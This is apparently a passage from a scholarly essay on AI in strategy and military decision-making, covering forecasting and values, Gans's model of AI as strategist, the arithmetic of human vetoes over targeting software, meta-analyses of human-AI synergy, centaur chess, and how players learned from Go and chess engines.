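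Nineteen people took part, including intelligence analysts, academics and ministry staff. In interviews averaging three hours, they estimated the chances of 22 events that a leader might fear, such as an all-out war with Syria or the loss of oil supplies from Iran. They estimated each chance first assuming that the talks succeeded and then assuming that they failed, with separate figures where the way the talks failed made a difference. Lanir and Kahneman didn't ask the leaders for numerical values, because they thought it completely unrealistic to get these for strategic decisions. They hoped that leaders would weigh the probabilities themselves.

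The report found that the main harm from failure would be a higher risk of war. The ministry's director-general said of the figure for war with Syria, "10 percent increase? That is a small difference." But by the formula, if a war is worth −200 on the scale used above, an extra 10 percentage points of risk subtracts 20, which is twice as bad as losing the island. Allon politely called the probabilities interesting, but he found the report very useful because a few of its judgements surprised him and made him think harder.

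The probabilities were also flawed, which Lanir and Kahneman noticed only decades later. The experts thought that failed talks would make war more likely, and they would surely have agreed that war could topple fragile governments in the region. Yet they said that failed talks would not affect the chance of regime change in Jordan or Saudi Arabia. They had apparently answered an easier question than the one the researchers asked, by judging only the direct effects of failure. Software that multiplied probabilities along the chain would have avoided this mistake. The case therefore supports having a machine estimate p, though it also casts doubt on getting u from a leader.

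A later American case went somewhat better. A State Department bureau used forecasting tournaments to help decide how much to spend on technology for clearing drug crops by hand in Colombia. CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, found that the forecasts had the most impact when they contradicted the office's consensus and when staff had a method for putting numbers on intangible values. Leaders may use probabilities more if someone also helps them put numbers on what they value, though one project in each country is thin evidence.

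Allon's reaction also suggests that people work out what they want partly by examining their options. A leader may not know how much she cares about the island until she sees what keeping it would require. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* describes goals in actual wars as "ambiguous, contested, and evolving", although military colleges teach officers to set clear goals first. The formula can still work if the team repeats the process several times, using new values to form new questions for the machine, but it fails if the leader enters her values once and waits for an answer.

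Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, doubt that anyone could write down u in full. They argue that an experienced soldier notices morally important features of a situation that no list contains. A targeting system might correctly identify an enemy combatant whom soldiers may lawfully kill, but miss the reasons to hold fire. They add that if people could codify this ability, developers probably would have built it into machines already. This argument is weak because engineers often manage later what they couldn't do before. Still, a list of values written before a crisis will probably omit something, and a person who sees the case itself has a chance to notice the omission.

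### Values inside the forecast

Even when goals are settled, whoever sets up the forecast can affect the decision by choosing which options it covers. Suppose the government in the island crisis could also impose a blockade, which would end the crisis with probability 0.8, lose the island with probability 0.2 and carry no risk of war. The leader who put the war at 30 would prefer the blockade, which scores −2, to the strike, which scores −3. If the software doesn't list the blockade, she will choose the strike, even though every forecast she saw was accurate and she applied her values correctly.

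Grouping outcomes can have the same effect. The 0.1 chance of "war" might consist of a 0.09 chance of a border war, worth −20, and a 0.01 chance of a nuclear war, worth −2,000. The strike then scores −1.8 − 20 = −21.8, far worse than waiting. A leader who took "war" to mean a border war would have ordered the strike. By using one category, the designers treated the difference between the two wars as unimportant, which is a value judgement, though it looks like a technical detail. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026) proposes that armed forces measure, among other things, the "representational fit" of their systems, which could catch a category that hides what a commander most needs to know.

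Language models further blur the line between forecasting and setting goals because they readily give advice. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* classes them as prediction machines, which fairly describes how they choose words. But their output may still be "on balance, a strike is the better course", which depends on a utility (u) as well as a probability (p). With the probabilities in the original example, that advice is right only if the war is worth less than 40. Staff can work out this threshold and ask the leader whether she agrees with it, but only if the model's output includes its probabilities and they match the reasoning behind its advice.

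James Johnson, a strategy scholar who writes for CSIS, a Washington think tank, expects machine prediction and human judgement to merge into a continuum. He thinks training and wargames could in principle keep them apart, but that cognitive biases, bureaucratic habits and pressure to move first will gradually erode the separation. He also lists questions that forecasting can't settle, such as which interests justify the deaths of soldiers and when a state close to war should back down.

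Governments rarely have a single answer to such questions. Suppose three ministers accept the same forecast for the island but rate the harm of a war at 20, 35 and 200. Two of the ratings are below the threshold of 40, so a majority vote favours the strike. The average is 85, so a system that averages the ratings recommends waiting. Neither rule is obviously right, and whoever sets up the software may decide whether the country strikes by choosing one of them. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect strained alliances and poor relations between soldiers and politicians to make agreement even harder. Writing down the numbers at least lets the ministers see that they disagree about how bad a war would be, so they can stop arguing about how likely it is.

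### Whether prediction is enough without a theory

Most of these difficulties concern values, but Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, question the machine's role as forecaster. They develop the argument Felin made in the debate over whether AI can do strategy, that AI predicts from existing data while people can reason from a theory about causes. Their main example is heavier-than-air flight. Around 1900, repeated failures suggested that powered human flight was impractical, and eminent scientists said so. A forecaster who relied only on those attempts would have advised the Wright brothers not to try. But the brothers had a theory of what a flying machine would need, and when the published figures proved unreliable, they built a wind tunnel to produce their own. Felin and Holweg call such a gap between what people believe and what the existing data support a "data–belief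 asymmetry". They think it lets people experiment in a directed way and so create new evidence.

Causes matter in ordinary forecasts too, because p(s | a) has to describe what would happen if the leader took the action, and past cases can be misleading. Suppose governments waited in 100 earlier crises, of which 80 were mild and 20 were severe. Waiting ended well in 56 of the mild crises but only four of the severe ones. A system that ignores severity will estimate that waiting works 60 per cent of the time, but in a severe crisis it works only 20 per cent of the time. If the island crisis is severe, waiting would therefore score −8 instead of −4, and the strike would be better if the harm from war were rated below 80. A machine can easily correct for this if the data record how severe each crisis was, but someone needs a theory of what ends crises to know that severity is worth recording.

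It is less clear that the theory has to come from a person. In *A Review of “Theory Is All You Need” by Felin and Holwig*, a reply on a personal website, Hunter rejects the claim that AI systems are inherently unable to form causal theories. AlphaGo Zero also generated its own data by playing itself, but it had the exact rules of Go, and nobody has exact rules for a war. A language model can propose a causal theory and an experiment to test it, so the practical difference between people and AI may be who can run the experiment and learn from the result.

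People can also hold on to a wrong theory for too long. Lanir and Kahneman recall that in 1975 Israel was still recovering from the surprise attack of 1973, which many blamed on the intelligence services' blind loyalty to a mistaken idea of the enemy's intentions. That was also a data–belief asymmetry. The Wrights could test their beliefs cheaply, with model wings and gliders, and try again when a test failed. A leader who tests a theory of deterrence by striking a neighbour can't repeat the experiment. Felin and Holweg's argument is therefore most convincing for new products and inventions, and weaker for irreversible decisions, where a bold theory that contradicts the evidence can do the most harm.

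### Getting a strategy carried out

The formula also assumes that subordinates will carry out the action a leader chooses. The 0.6 probability that waiting will end the crisis is no use if an admiral who disagrees sends ships to the island anyway. In *AI as Strategist*, Gans (2025) models this problem by supposing that an AI system takes over the strategist's job. He introduces it with a *Star Trek* episode in which an android takes command of a starship, makes sound decisions without explaining them and loses his crew's trust.

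The model builds on Van den Steen's theory, in which a strategy is a few choices that guide the rest. An organisation makes three decisions. Each decision k earns an amount αₖ if it is right when considered alone, and each pair of decisions earns γ if they fit together:

revenue = Σ αₖ × [1 if decision k is right, 0 if not] + γ × (number of pairs that fit)

A luxury brand and a cheap, high-volume factory don't fit together, though each may look like a good idea on its own. A strategist can add value by improving individual choices or by making sure they fit together. Someone who knows less about store design than a manager does can still improve results by seeing that the stores must suit the company's chosen market.

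The strategist may have formal control over a decision, or may only be able to announce a recommendation. Let A be the chance that the AI's choice is right, M the chance that the manager's is, and ρ the chance that the manager follows the AI's advice. With control, the decision is right with probability A. With advice alone, it is right with probability

ρA + (1 − ρ)M

In one of Gans's examples, an AI is right about a supply chain 90 per cent of the time and the manager 80 per cent, and the manager follows the AI's advice 85 per cent of the time. The resulting decision is right 88.5 per cent of the time, so giving the AI formal control would add only 1.5 percentage points. On entering a new market, the AI is right 70 per cent of the time and the manager 60 per cent, and the manager follows the advice 40 per cent of the time. The decision is then right 64 per cent of the time, and formal control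 would add 6 points. Gans concludes that an AI needs formal authority least where it is most capable, because people see that it performs well and willingly follow its advice.

The numbers are Gans's own illustrations, and he acknowledges that the model assumes AI does well with plentiful data and people do well in ambiguous situations. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and a later step in it is hard to reconcile with the formula above. That step reduces the value of the AI's advice when the manager has little confidence in her own judgement, but a manager who adopts the AI's choice should be right as often as the AI is. The basic point still holds, because the gain from control is (1 − ρ)(A − M), which shrinks as people become more willing to follow the advice.

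Gans turns the model into recommendations in *AI as strategist*, an article published in a business school magazine in winter 2026. A retailer could let AI advise on stock levels, since store managers would soon see that its forecasts work. People should keep authority over whether a brand suits a foreign culture. For cases in between, where there are data but people still disagree, he suggests that a firm might give the AI formal control at first, under human oversight, and reduce it as trust grows. He also thinks AI might have an advantage in winning agreement, because it could explain the same plan to every manager at once.

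Giving an AI control to overcome disagreement is sensible only if it is more accurate than the people who disagree. The model treats the strategist's confidence as the chance that it is right, so it overstates the accuracy of an overconfident system. Suppose the AI in the market-entry example is right only half the time and the other figures stay the same. Advice alone then gives the right decision 56 per cent of the time, and formal control reduces that to 50 per cent. The managers' reluctance to follow the AI, which looked like an obstacle when the AI was right, now prevents some of its mistakes. An army or a government that overrides its officers' doubts would lose that protection and might discover a mistake only after a strike.

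## When a human and an AI together beat the better of the two

In Gans's model, managers follow the AI's advice equally often whether it is right or wrong, so the team's accuracy always falls between the AI's and their own. Synergy, where the team beats the better of its two members, requires the person to reject wrong advice more often than right advice. How much more often depends on how good the AI is.

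### The arithmetic of a veto

Suppose software recommends strikes on vehicles that it classifies as military, and an officer either approves each strike or holds fire. Let a be the probability that a recommendation is right, h the share of wrong recommendations that she overrides, and f the share of right ones that she overrides by mistake. The team is right when she approves a right recommendation or blocks a wrong one:

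team accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)h

Without her, accuracy is a. Her veto raises it only if the errors she catches, (1 − a)h, outnumber the errors she introduces, af. That condition is the same as

h / f > a / (1 − a)

Suppose 90 of the software's 100 recommendations are right, and an officer overrides half of the wrong ones and a tenth of the right ones. She corrects 5 errors and introduces 9, so the team is right 86 times, whereas the software alone would have been right 90 times. She is five times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one, but to improve on the software she would have to be more than nine times as likely. If the software is right 99 per cent of the time, she would have to be more than 99 times as likely. An officer who still catches half of the errors would then have to reject fewer than about one in 200 of the right recommendations.

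If an officer overrules the software every time she disagrees with it, the team is exactly as accurate as she is, so her veto helps only if she is more accurate than the software overall. If she is less accurate, she has to accept some of the outputs she disagrees with and overrule the software only where she has unusually good grounds.

Testing whether an officer meets the condition takes many cases. A system that is right 99 per cent of the time makes only about ten errors in a thousand recommendations. If the officer catches five of them, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 80 per cent.

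### Why a less accurate team can be worth having

So far a strike on civilians has counted the same as a missed military target. Let L be the cost of acting on a wrong recommendation and C the cost of rejecting a right one. The veto now reduces the total cost if

(1 − a)hL > afC

which means that h/f must exceed a/(1 − a) multiplied by C/L. If hitting a civilian vehicle is 100 times as bad as letting a military one go, the threshold falls from 9 to 0.09 for software that is right 90 per cent of the time, and from 99 to 0.99 for software that is right 99 per cent of the time. The officer in the example passes easily. In 100 recommendations, she prevents five wrongful strikes, which saves 500 on this scale, and blocks nine justified ones, which costs 9. With her veto the team makes 14 mistakes instead of 10, but most of them are cheap.

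A threshold below 1 is suspicious, though, because someone who vetoed at random would pass both tests. They would reject right and wrong recommendations equally often, so h/f would be 1. They would pass because, at these costs, nobody should order the strikes on the software's word alone. A fair assessment therefore compares the officer both with a rule that approves every strike and with one that refuses every strike. The table gives the average cost per recommendation, in units of C, when h is 0.5 and f is 0.1.

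| Policy | Software right 90% of the time | Software right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every strike | 10.0 | 1.00 |
| Officer reviews each strike | 5.1 | 0.60 |
| Refuse every strike | 0.9 | 0.99 |

With the weaker software, refusing everything does by far the least harm, and the officer only limits the damage from a system that nobody should be using this way. With the stronger software, the two blanket rules do about the same amount of harm, and the officer's ability to tell the cases apart reduces it by about 40 per cent.

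The calculation also assumes that wrongly holding fire does less harm than wrongly firing, but the opposite may be true for a ship's crew under missile attack. If rejecting a correct warning does 100 times as much harm as firing at nothing, the threshold for software that is right 90 per cent of the time rises to 900, and a human veto will almost certainly do harm.

In their 2024 review, Vaccaro and colleagues use radiology and bail decisions to argue that including people may be worthwhile even when the AI is more accurate on average, if those people reduce the number of rare but very costly errors. It is far from certain that they would. The formula treats all wrong recommendations as equally bad and equally easy to catch, so an officer who catches half of the errors, all of them minor, has the same h as one who catches the half that would have been disasters.

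### What experiments have found

Most experiments report how well a team scored, without separating h from f. They also score different things, such as accuracy, speed or the quality of a text. To put them on one scale, reviewers use Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a small correction for small samples:

g = (M₁ − M₂) / s × (1 − 3 / (4(n₁ + n₂) − 9))

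M₁ and M₂ are the two averages, s is the standard deviation, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in each group. If 20 analysts with an AI average 75 points and 20 without one average 70, with a standard deviation of 10, g is 0.5 before the correction and 0.49 after it. Researchers conventionally call a g of about 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

The largest collection of such results is *AutoAnalysis*, a self-updating review. In its October 2026 data, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI. Human-AI teams did better than people working alone by g = 0.53, which is clear evidence of augmentation. If scores follow a bell curve, the average assisted person did better than about 70 per cent of unassisted people.

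Only 171 of the effect sizes, from 54 experiments, came with a test of the AI alone. In those, the team did worse than the better of its two members by 0.35 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). Leaving out the eight experiments with unusually extreme results shrinks the loss to 0.20.

The 2024 review found the same pattern with older systems, most of which were not generative. It covered 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, all of which also tested the AI alone. Augmentation was 0.64 and synergy was −0.23. The two reviews share almost no studies, so the loss is unlikely to come from one generation of AI or one batch of experiments. It is harder to say whether the loss is growing, because the margins of error overlap and the reviews used different rules for which studies to include.

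These averages combine gains and losses, as we would expect from the veto arithmetic. In the 2024 review, the team beat both the human and the AI by 0.46 when the human alone was better than the AI alone, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better.

One experiment in that review shows this split across two tasks with the same design and an equally accurate AI. When people sorted fake hotel reviews from real ones, they were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, and people who saw the AI's answer before deciding were right 69 per cent of the time. With photographs of birds, people alone scored 81 per cent, the AI again scored 73, and the two together reached 90. To beat the AI on the hotel reviews, people had to reject its wrong answers at more than 2.7 times the rate at which they rejected its right ones (0.73/0.27), and they didn't. Malone,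 who co-wrote the review, suggests in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* that people who are better at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust the machine. The review didn't test this hypothesis, and there are other reasons why people override the AI badly.

This result is awkward for strategy because the case for using an AI system is strongest where it outperforms the staff, which is also where a human veto is most likely to lower average accuracy.

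The type of task also mattered in the 2024 meta-analysis. When people chose from a fixed set of options, as a commander does when picking one of three plans, the teams did worse than the better member alone (effect size −0.27). When people created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, the teams did better (0.19), though that estimate rests on 34 effect sizes and the true effect could easily be zero. A staff that drafts plans with a language model is doing this second kind of task. The experiments often used online workers, so they are not enough to show that the difference holds in military work. If it does, the drafting stage is the better place to look for synergy.

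The way the partners divide the work may matter too. In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 review, the AI gave its input and then a person made the final decision, so both were mostly doing the same job. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to each side in advance. Their average gain was 0.22, but the margin of error was so wide that this is very weak evidence. By 2026, with more evidence available, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where humans and AI divided the labour, measured against both the human alone (p = 0.005) and the better of the two (p = 0.031).

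The second of these p-values is weak support because Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features without correcting for the number of tests. They call the analysis exploratory. Experiments that divide the labour may also differ from the others in ways that nobody recorded. And a team with a better synergy result can still do worse than the better of the human and the AI alone, just by a smaller margin. Vaccaro and colleagues call for controlled experiments to settle the matter.

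The review also lists limits to its main findings. The few experiments that tested the AI alone may not be typical of the rest. The review left out unpublished and non-English work. Smaller experiments tended to report larger augmentation, which can happen when disappointing small studies go unpublished, so the estimate of 0.53 may be too high.

The method has its own risks, because AI agents searched for the papers, screened and read them, and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they call a sanity check. A second AI agent, built on another company's model, agreed with 90 per cent of the screening decisions and 83 per cent of the decisions after full reading, and found no wrong figures in the 30 papers whose numbers it checked. These checks suggest that the numbers were copied correctly, but they don't rule out mistakes that both models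 would make. The 2024 review, which people did by hand, is for now the main reason to trust the direction of the result.

Both reviews provide evidence about the first inequality, which counts all errors equally, but they don't show how often the people in these teams stopped a disaster. Vaccaro says in the MIT Sloan article that organisations tend to overestimate how well their existing systems work, and recommends randomised trials comparing the human alone, the AI alone and the team. Such trials are possible for an air force's target identification but not for a government's decisions to go to war.

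### Where synergy can come from

In the Kickstarter study, Csaszar and colleagues put the scores of the best investor and the best model on a common scale, added them and ranked the projects by the total. This hybrid ranking had a correlation of 0.67 with the money the projects raised, compared with 0.45 for the investor alone and 0.74 for the model alone. The hybrid therefore beat the investor but not the model, which is augmentation without synergy. Other ways of combining the rankings gave similar results.

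Csaszar and colleagues warn of an "augmentation trap", in which a firm takes a forecast that is already better than a human's and makes it worse by adding a human check. They acknowledge that the investor and the model never interacted. An investor who could question the model, or correct it on one project and leave the other 29 alone, might have done better than an equal-weight sum.

The gap in skill also seems to matter. The same investor combined with Llama 3.1 70B, a weaker model that also scored about 0.45 alone, reached 0.51. With 30 projects, a gain of that size could be luck, but it is what the theory of combining forecasts would predict. If a person's errors have a standard deviation of σ₁ and the machine's have a standard deviation of σ₂, the error of their simple average has a standard deviation of

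½√(σ₁² + σ₂² + 2rσ₁σ₂)

where r is the correlation between their errors. Suppose an AI's estimates of an enemy's ammunition stocks are typically off by 10 per cent and an analyst's by 15 per cent. If their errors are independent (r = 0), the average is typically off by only 9.0 per cent, which beats both. If r is 0.5, it is off by 10.9 per cent, and the staff should have used the AI alone.

So a weaker forecaster can improve a stronger one's estimate if she is not too much weaker and makes different mistakes. An analyst who reads the AI's estimate before forming her own will tend to move towards it, which raises r and removes much of what she could have contributed. The same happens if she and the AI rely on the same faulty intelligence report. Two language models can also complement each other. In the Kickstarter study, the best result of any pair was 0.77, from the two best models combined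 without a human, although that gain was not statistically significant either.

Private information is another source of synergy, and the Kickstarter study excluded it by design, because everybody read the same summaries. In war, people often know things that nobody has entered into the system. Suppose the officer who reviews strikes hears something relevant in a fifth of cases, such as a call from a village about a wedding convoy, and judges those cases correctly 95 per cent of the time. In the other cases she accepts the software's answer. If the software is right 90 per cent of the time in both kinds of case, she catches 19 per cent of its errors and overrides only 1 per cent of its right answers. The ratio of 19 exceeds the threshold of 9, and the team is right 91 per cent of the time.

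The gain is only one percentage point, even though she is disciplined and well informed. If the software improves to 99 per cent and she carries on as before, the team drops to 98.2 per cent, below the software alone. She might then do better to enter her information into the system, if the system can use it. Csaszar and colleagues conclude something similar about their own setting. They think people may add most by framing the question and gathering information before the forecast, and by acting on the forecast afterwards.

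The third source is sorting, or giving each case to whichever partner is stronger at that kind of case. Suppose 80 per cent of cases are familiar and 20 per cent are new. The AI is right 95 per cent of the time on familiar cases and 60 per cent on new ones, and people are right 80 per cent of the time on both. The AI alone gets 88 per cent right. If the AI takes the familiar cases and people take the new ones, the team gets 92 per cent right.

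But somebody has to recognise which cases are new. If a quarter of the cases of each kind go to the wrong partner, accuracy falls back to 88 per cent, which wipes out the gain. An opponent who wants to defeat the system will also try to make new cases look familiar, as the enemy does by leaving the bridge standing as a decoy.

### Human-computer teams in chess

People who argue for human-AI teams often cite chess. A year after losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov introduced "advanced chess", in which a player consults a chess program, or engine, during the game. Later freestyle tournaments were open to people, engines and mixed teams known as centaurs. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) reports that eight of these tournaments took place between 2005 and 2008, and that centaurs consistently finished first, even though engines alone were already stronger than any human.

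People have also applied the chess example to other fields. *The centaur programmer* (2023) cites the 2005 chess tournament as a reason to expect that programmers working with AI will outperform AI alone. *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024) applies the centaur idea to tools that would help military planners and battlefield commanders.

This story is heavily relied on but thinly documented. Shoresh and Loewenstein cite a single earlier publication for both the tournament results and the players' explanations of their success. Another much-cited account is a 2010 essay by Kasparov, who was not a neutral observer because he had introduced advanced chess. A tournament win also doesn't show what the human contributed. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) points out that freestyle teams could run several engines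 at once. Such a team might beat a single engine because it has more engines, with its human members adding little chess judgement.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) provides better data on which human skills mattered. It compared the same players' results in ordinary chess, in centaur chess, and in engine tournaments, where people choose and tune an engine that then plays by itself. Skill at ordinary chess did not predict who won in the two formats that used engines. Results there depended on skill at working with engines, which was unrelated or even negatively related to skill at ordinary chess. If the same were true in war, the best generals would not necessarily be the best people to supervise an AI planner, but nobody has shown that it is. The study also can't show whether a centaur was stronger than an engine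 alone, because its centaurs played other centaurs.

The usual account is that engines became so strong that human partners had nothing left to add. Ciancarini and Pareschi argue that when the engine's move is nearly always the best available, a person has few chances to improve on it and many chances to spoil it, so human intervention becomes an "asymmetric error channel". This is the veto threshold with a close to 1. They think people could still add something by selecting and tuning the engines. Their account of the decline is a convincing argument, but they don't report any matches between centaurs and later engines that would test it.

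Shoresh and Loewenstein provide some indirect evidence from a chess simulation. They paired Maia, a program that had learned only from human games and played like a strong amateur, with Leela, which had learned only by playing itself. Whenever the two disagreed about a move, a "manager" program chose between their suggestions. Each team played 1,000 games against the chess engine Stockfish, scoring one point for a win and half a point for a draw.

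When the partners were about equally strong, Maia alone averaged 0.40 points per game and Leela alone 0.35. With a strong engine as manager, the team scored 0.48, and an even stronger engine raised that only to 0.50. The team scored 0.54 with a different manager, which had no built-in knowledge of chess and no access to the suggested moves. This manager had learned from the results of past games which partner to rely on in each kind of position.

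So knowing the partners helped more than being an expert at the game. Shoresh and Loewenstein suspect that the expert manager chose moves that it could have followed up well itself, but that Maia and Leela could not. A brilliant chief of staff would make the same mistake if she picked plans that her army couldn't carry out.

The researchers then replaced Leela with stronger and stronger versions while keeping Maia the same. Both managers still beat Leela alone when the gap between the partners was moderate, but neither did when it was larger. Even then, an "oracle" that could simulate how the game would continue against the actual opponent achieved a substantial gain. The weaker partner was still sometimes right at important moments, but no realistic manager could identify those moments.

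No humans took part in the simulation, and Maia, unlike a human player, chose its moves without calculating ahead. The simulation therefore supports the idea that synergy shrinks as the gap widens, but it does not show where the limit lies for real people. Studies with people could help, but they are rare. Ciancarini and Pareschi mapped 84 groups of chess studies from 2023 to 2026. Only seven examined human-AI synergy, and none of those involved a language model.

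Chess also lacks one of the three sources of synergy, information that only the human has, because both partners see the whole board. The decline of human-engine chess teams is a good reason to doubt that a commander can spot a much stronger system's bad recommendations just by looking at them. But it is a much weaker reason to ignore her when she may know something the system doesn't, for example because she has just spoken to the ambassador of the neutral country whose freight crosses the bridge.

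## How people learn strategy from a stronger machine

Chess professionals can rarely improve on an engine's move, but they constantly train with engines and learn from them. Advocates of human-AI learning systems hope that planning staffs and boards of directors can do something similar. People would become better strategists by studying the machine's choices, the machine would improve from their corrections, and the organisation would keep what both had learned. If this worked, it would narrow the skill gap that makes a human veto unreliable.

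### The loop and its weak links

Suppose a brigade uses the same planning software for a year. The software recommends a plan, and an officer compares it with her own and works out why they differ. She accepts or corrects the recommendation, and the brigade acts and sees the result. The officer, the software and the brigade's written procedures all change in response.

An officer learns little from comparing her plan with the software's unless she made hers first. She also needs to find out why the software recommends its plan. If it recommends moving the artillery to the east bank and she can't tell why, she may remember the move and repeat it in a situation where it does harm.

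The officer who vetoed strike recommendations corrected 5 errors and introduced 9. Training the software on her vetoes without checking them against results would therefore add more errors than it removed.

The organisation can also lose its knowledge of how the software behaves. Officers change posts every few years and take what they have learned with them. When the supplier installs a new model, what officers learned about the old one may no longer apply.

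In *Game Interactive Learning*, Xing, Wu and colleagues at Tsinghua University and the Qiyuan Laboratory in Beijing propose a formal version of this loop. They describe each situation by the state of the environment and encoded human knowledge, and divide each action into a human part and a machine part. People first write their experience into the system as rules and starting strategies. The machine then improves on these by playing huge numbers of games. Finally, people examine why the new strategy does better, update the encoded knowledge, and start again.

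Xing and colleagues tried this in two small computer wargames. In the larger one, three strategies written from expert experience won between 35 and 39 per cent of games against eight built-in programs. A neural network that first imitated all three won 44 per cent. Further training by self-play raised its average to 88.7 per cent, calculated from the eight win rates in the paper (the paper gives the average as 93.5). The study didn't measure whether anyone learned anything from the network.

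Their smaller game, a tank battle, shows how people can overlook a good option at the first step. The paper lists how often each of four tactics beats each of the others, keeps two tactics per side, and calculates each side's best mix of its two. With these mixes, Red wins about 62 per cent of battles. According to the same list, Blue could cut that to about 54 per cent by switching to an ambush, which was not one of the two tactics kept for Blue. An officer who studied only the calculation would miss the ambush, though self-play might find it later.

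In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991), the management scholar James March modelled an organisation whose members gradually adopt its shared beliefs, while the organisation adopts the beliefs of members who are right more often than it is. If members conform too quickly, the organisation has nothing new to learn from them, so it can end up knowing more when some members are slow to conform.

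Sturm and colleagues (2021) added learning machines to this model in *Coordinating Human and Machine Learning for Effective Organizational Learning*. In their simulations, the machines reduced the need for people to explore new ideas. Human adjustments to the machines usually helped but sometimes did harm. Simulations like these can only suggest ideas to test, and one is that an army should keep some planners who don't use the software.

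### Go after AlphaGo

The largest body of evidence that experts can learn from a superhuman program comes from Go. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, studied more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of their games. For each position, a superhuman program called KataGo chose its own best move and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the player's. The quality of the player's move is

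100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

with both rates in per cent. If KataGo's move would give a 52 per cent chance of winning and the player's gives 49 per cent, the player scores 97.

The quality of players' moves barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and other superhuman programs appeared in 2017. Players also began to depart from known sequences of moves earlier in the game. In each game, the researchers identified the first move that produced a sequence not found in any earlier game in their records. Before the programs arrived, these novel moves were on average 0.61 points worse than other moves. Afterwards the difference was 0.09 points, because novel moves had improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60.

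Players could have achieved some of this by memorising the programs' moves, but the roughly 60 per cent of human moves that differed from KataGo's first choice also improved. So did moves 21 to 50, although by move 21 about 99 per cent of games have reached a sequence nobody has played before. To stop copied AI openings from counting as new, the researchers also added 600,000 simulated AI moves to the records, as if they dated from just before 2016, and the rise in novelty hardly changed.

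These tests make pure memorisation unlikely, but the study has no comparison group, so other changes in professional Go after 2016 could have contributed to the improvement. KataGo is also closely related to the programs that players learned from. If they all overrate the same kind of move, a player who copies it gets an inflated score. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established whether novelty caused the improvement.

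### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Go professionals had to work out the programs' ideas for themselves. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract such ideas directly from AlphaZero and teach them to people. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing itself, without any human games.

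Its network turns each position into a long list of numbers. The researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines that it considered and rejected, and looked for a vector v that satisfied

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's numbers for the chosen and the rejected line. The chosen line then contains more of whatever v stands for. (The inequality is reversed for plans that avoid something.) Many vectors can meet these conditions, so the researchers took the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which sets most of them to zero and keeps the idea simple.

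To find concepts that could be taught, the researchers kept a candidate only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples, which eliminated 97.6 per cent. They then dropped 27.1 per cent of the remainder because AlphaZero's games accounted for them no better than human games did.

Four leading grandmasters took part, all current or former world champions. They first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's best continuations, without any explanation in words. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as right if it matched AlphaZero's move.

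| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25 per cent to 47 per cent. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved his bishop straight to a sensible square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, tempting the opponent to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakens the opponent's king, which in one continuation makes a queen sacrifice worthwhile four moves later. Players already knew about provoking weaknesses, but not for this purpose.

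Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, which is fair because it had only four players and no control group that practised without AlphaZero's solutions. The grandmasters may also have simply learned to look for stranger moves, though the researchers think such experienced players are less likely to be influenced this way. The study didn't test whether the players still knew the concepts months later or won more games.

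An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), describes the failures in more detail. One concept involved giving up material for space. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson, but rejected AlphaZero's move in a later puzzle because he worried about losing material. The grandmasters also often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then played a different one. The researchers suspect that players fell back on old habits even when they had learned the idea. A commander under fire would presumably find it at least as hard to act on an idea that goes against her training.

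### Chess computers as training partners

People can also learn from much weaker machines. In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) studied how the first home chess computers affected players. Western Europeans could buy them from 1977, but players in the Soviet Union mostly couldn't until 1989. The study follows about 20,000 players and 500,000 tournament games from 1970 to 2000, and compares how much players in each region improved while only one region had the machines.

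Access raised a player's Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, by about 11 points. If two players' ratings differ by d, the stronger one's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A player with an 11-point rating lead has an expected score of 0.516 per game, compared with 0.5 for equal players. The gain is small, but it is an average over everyone in the region, including people who never used a chess computer.

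Other details suggest that the machines caused the improvement. Early models always opened the same way when they played White, so people usually took White against them. Players' results improved more with White than with Black. Only players weaker than the best machine on sale at the time benefited, and those with few tournaments nearby benefited more. A machine can therefore be most useful to people who are short of good human opponents, as most generals and chief executives are.

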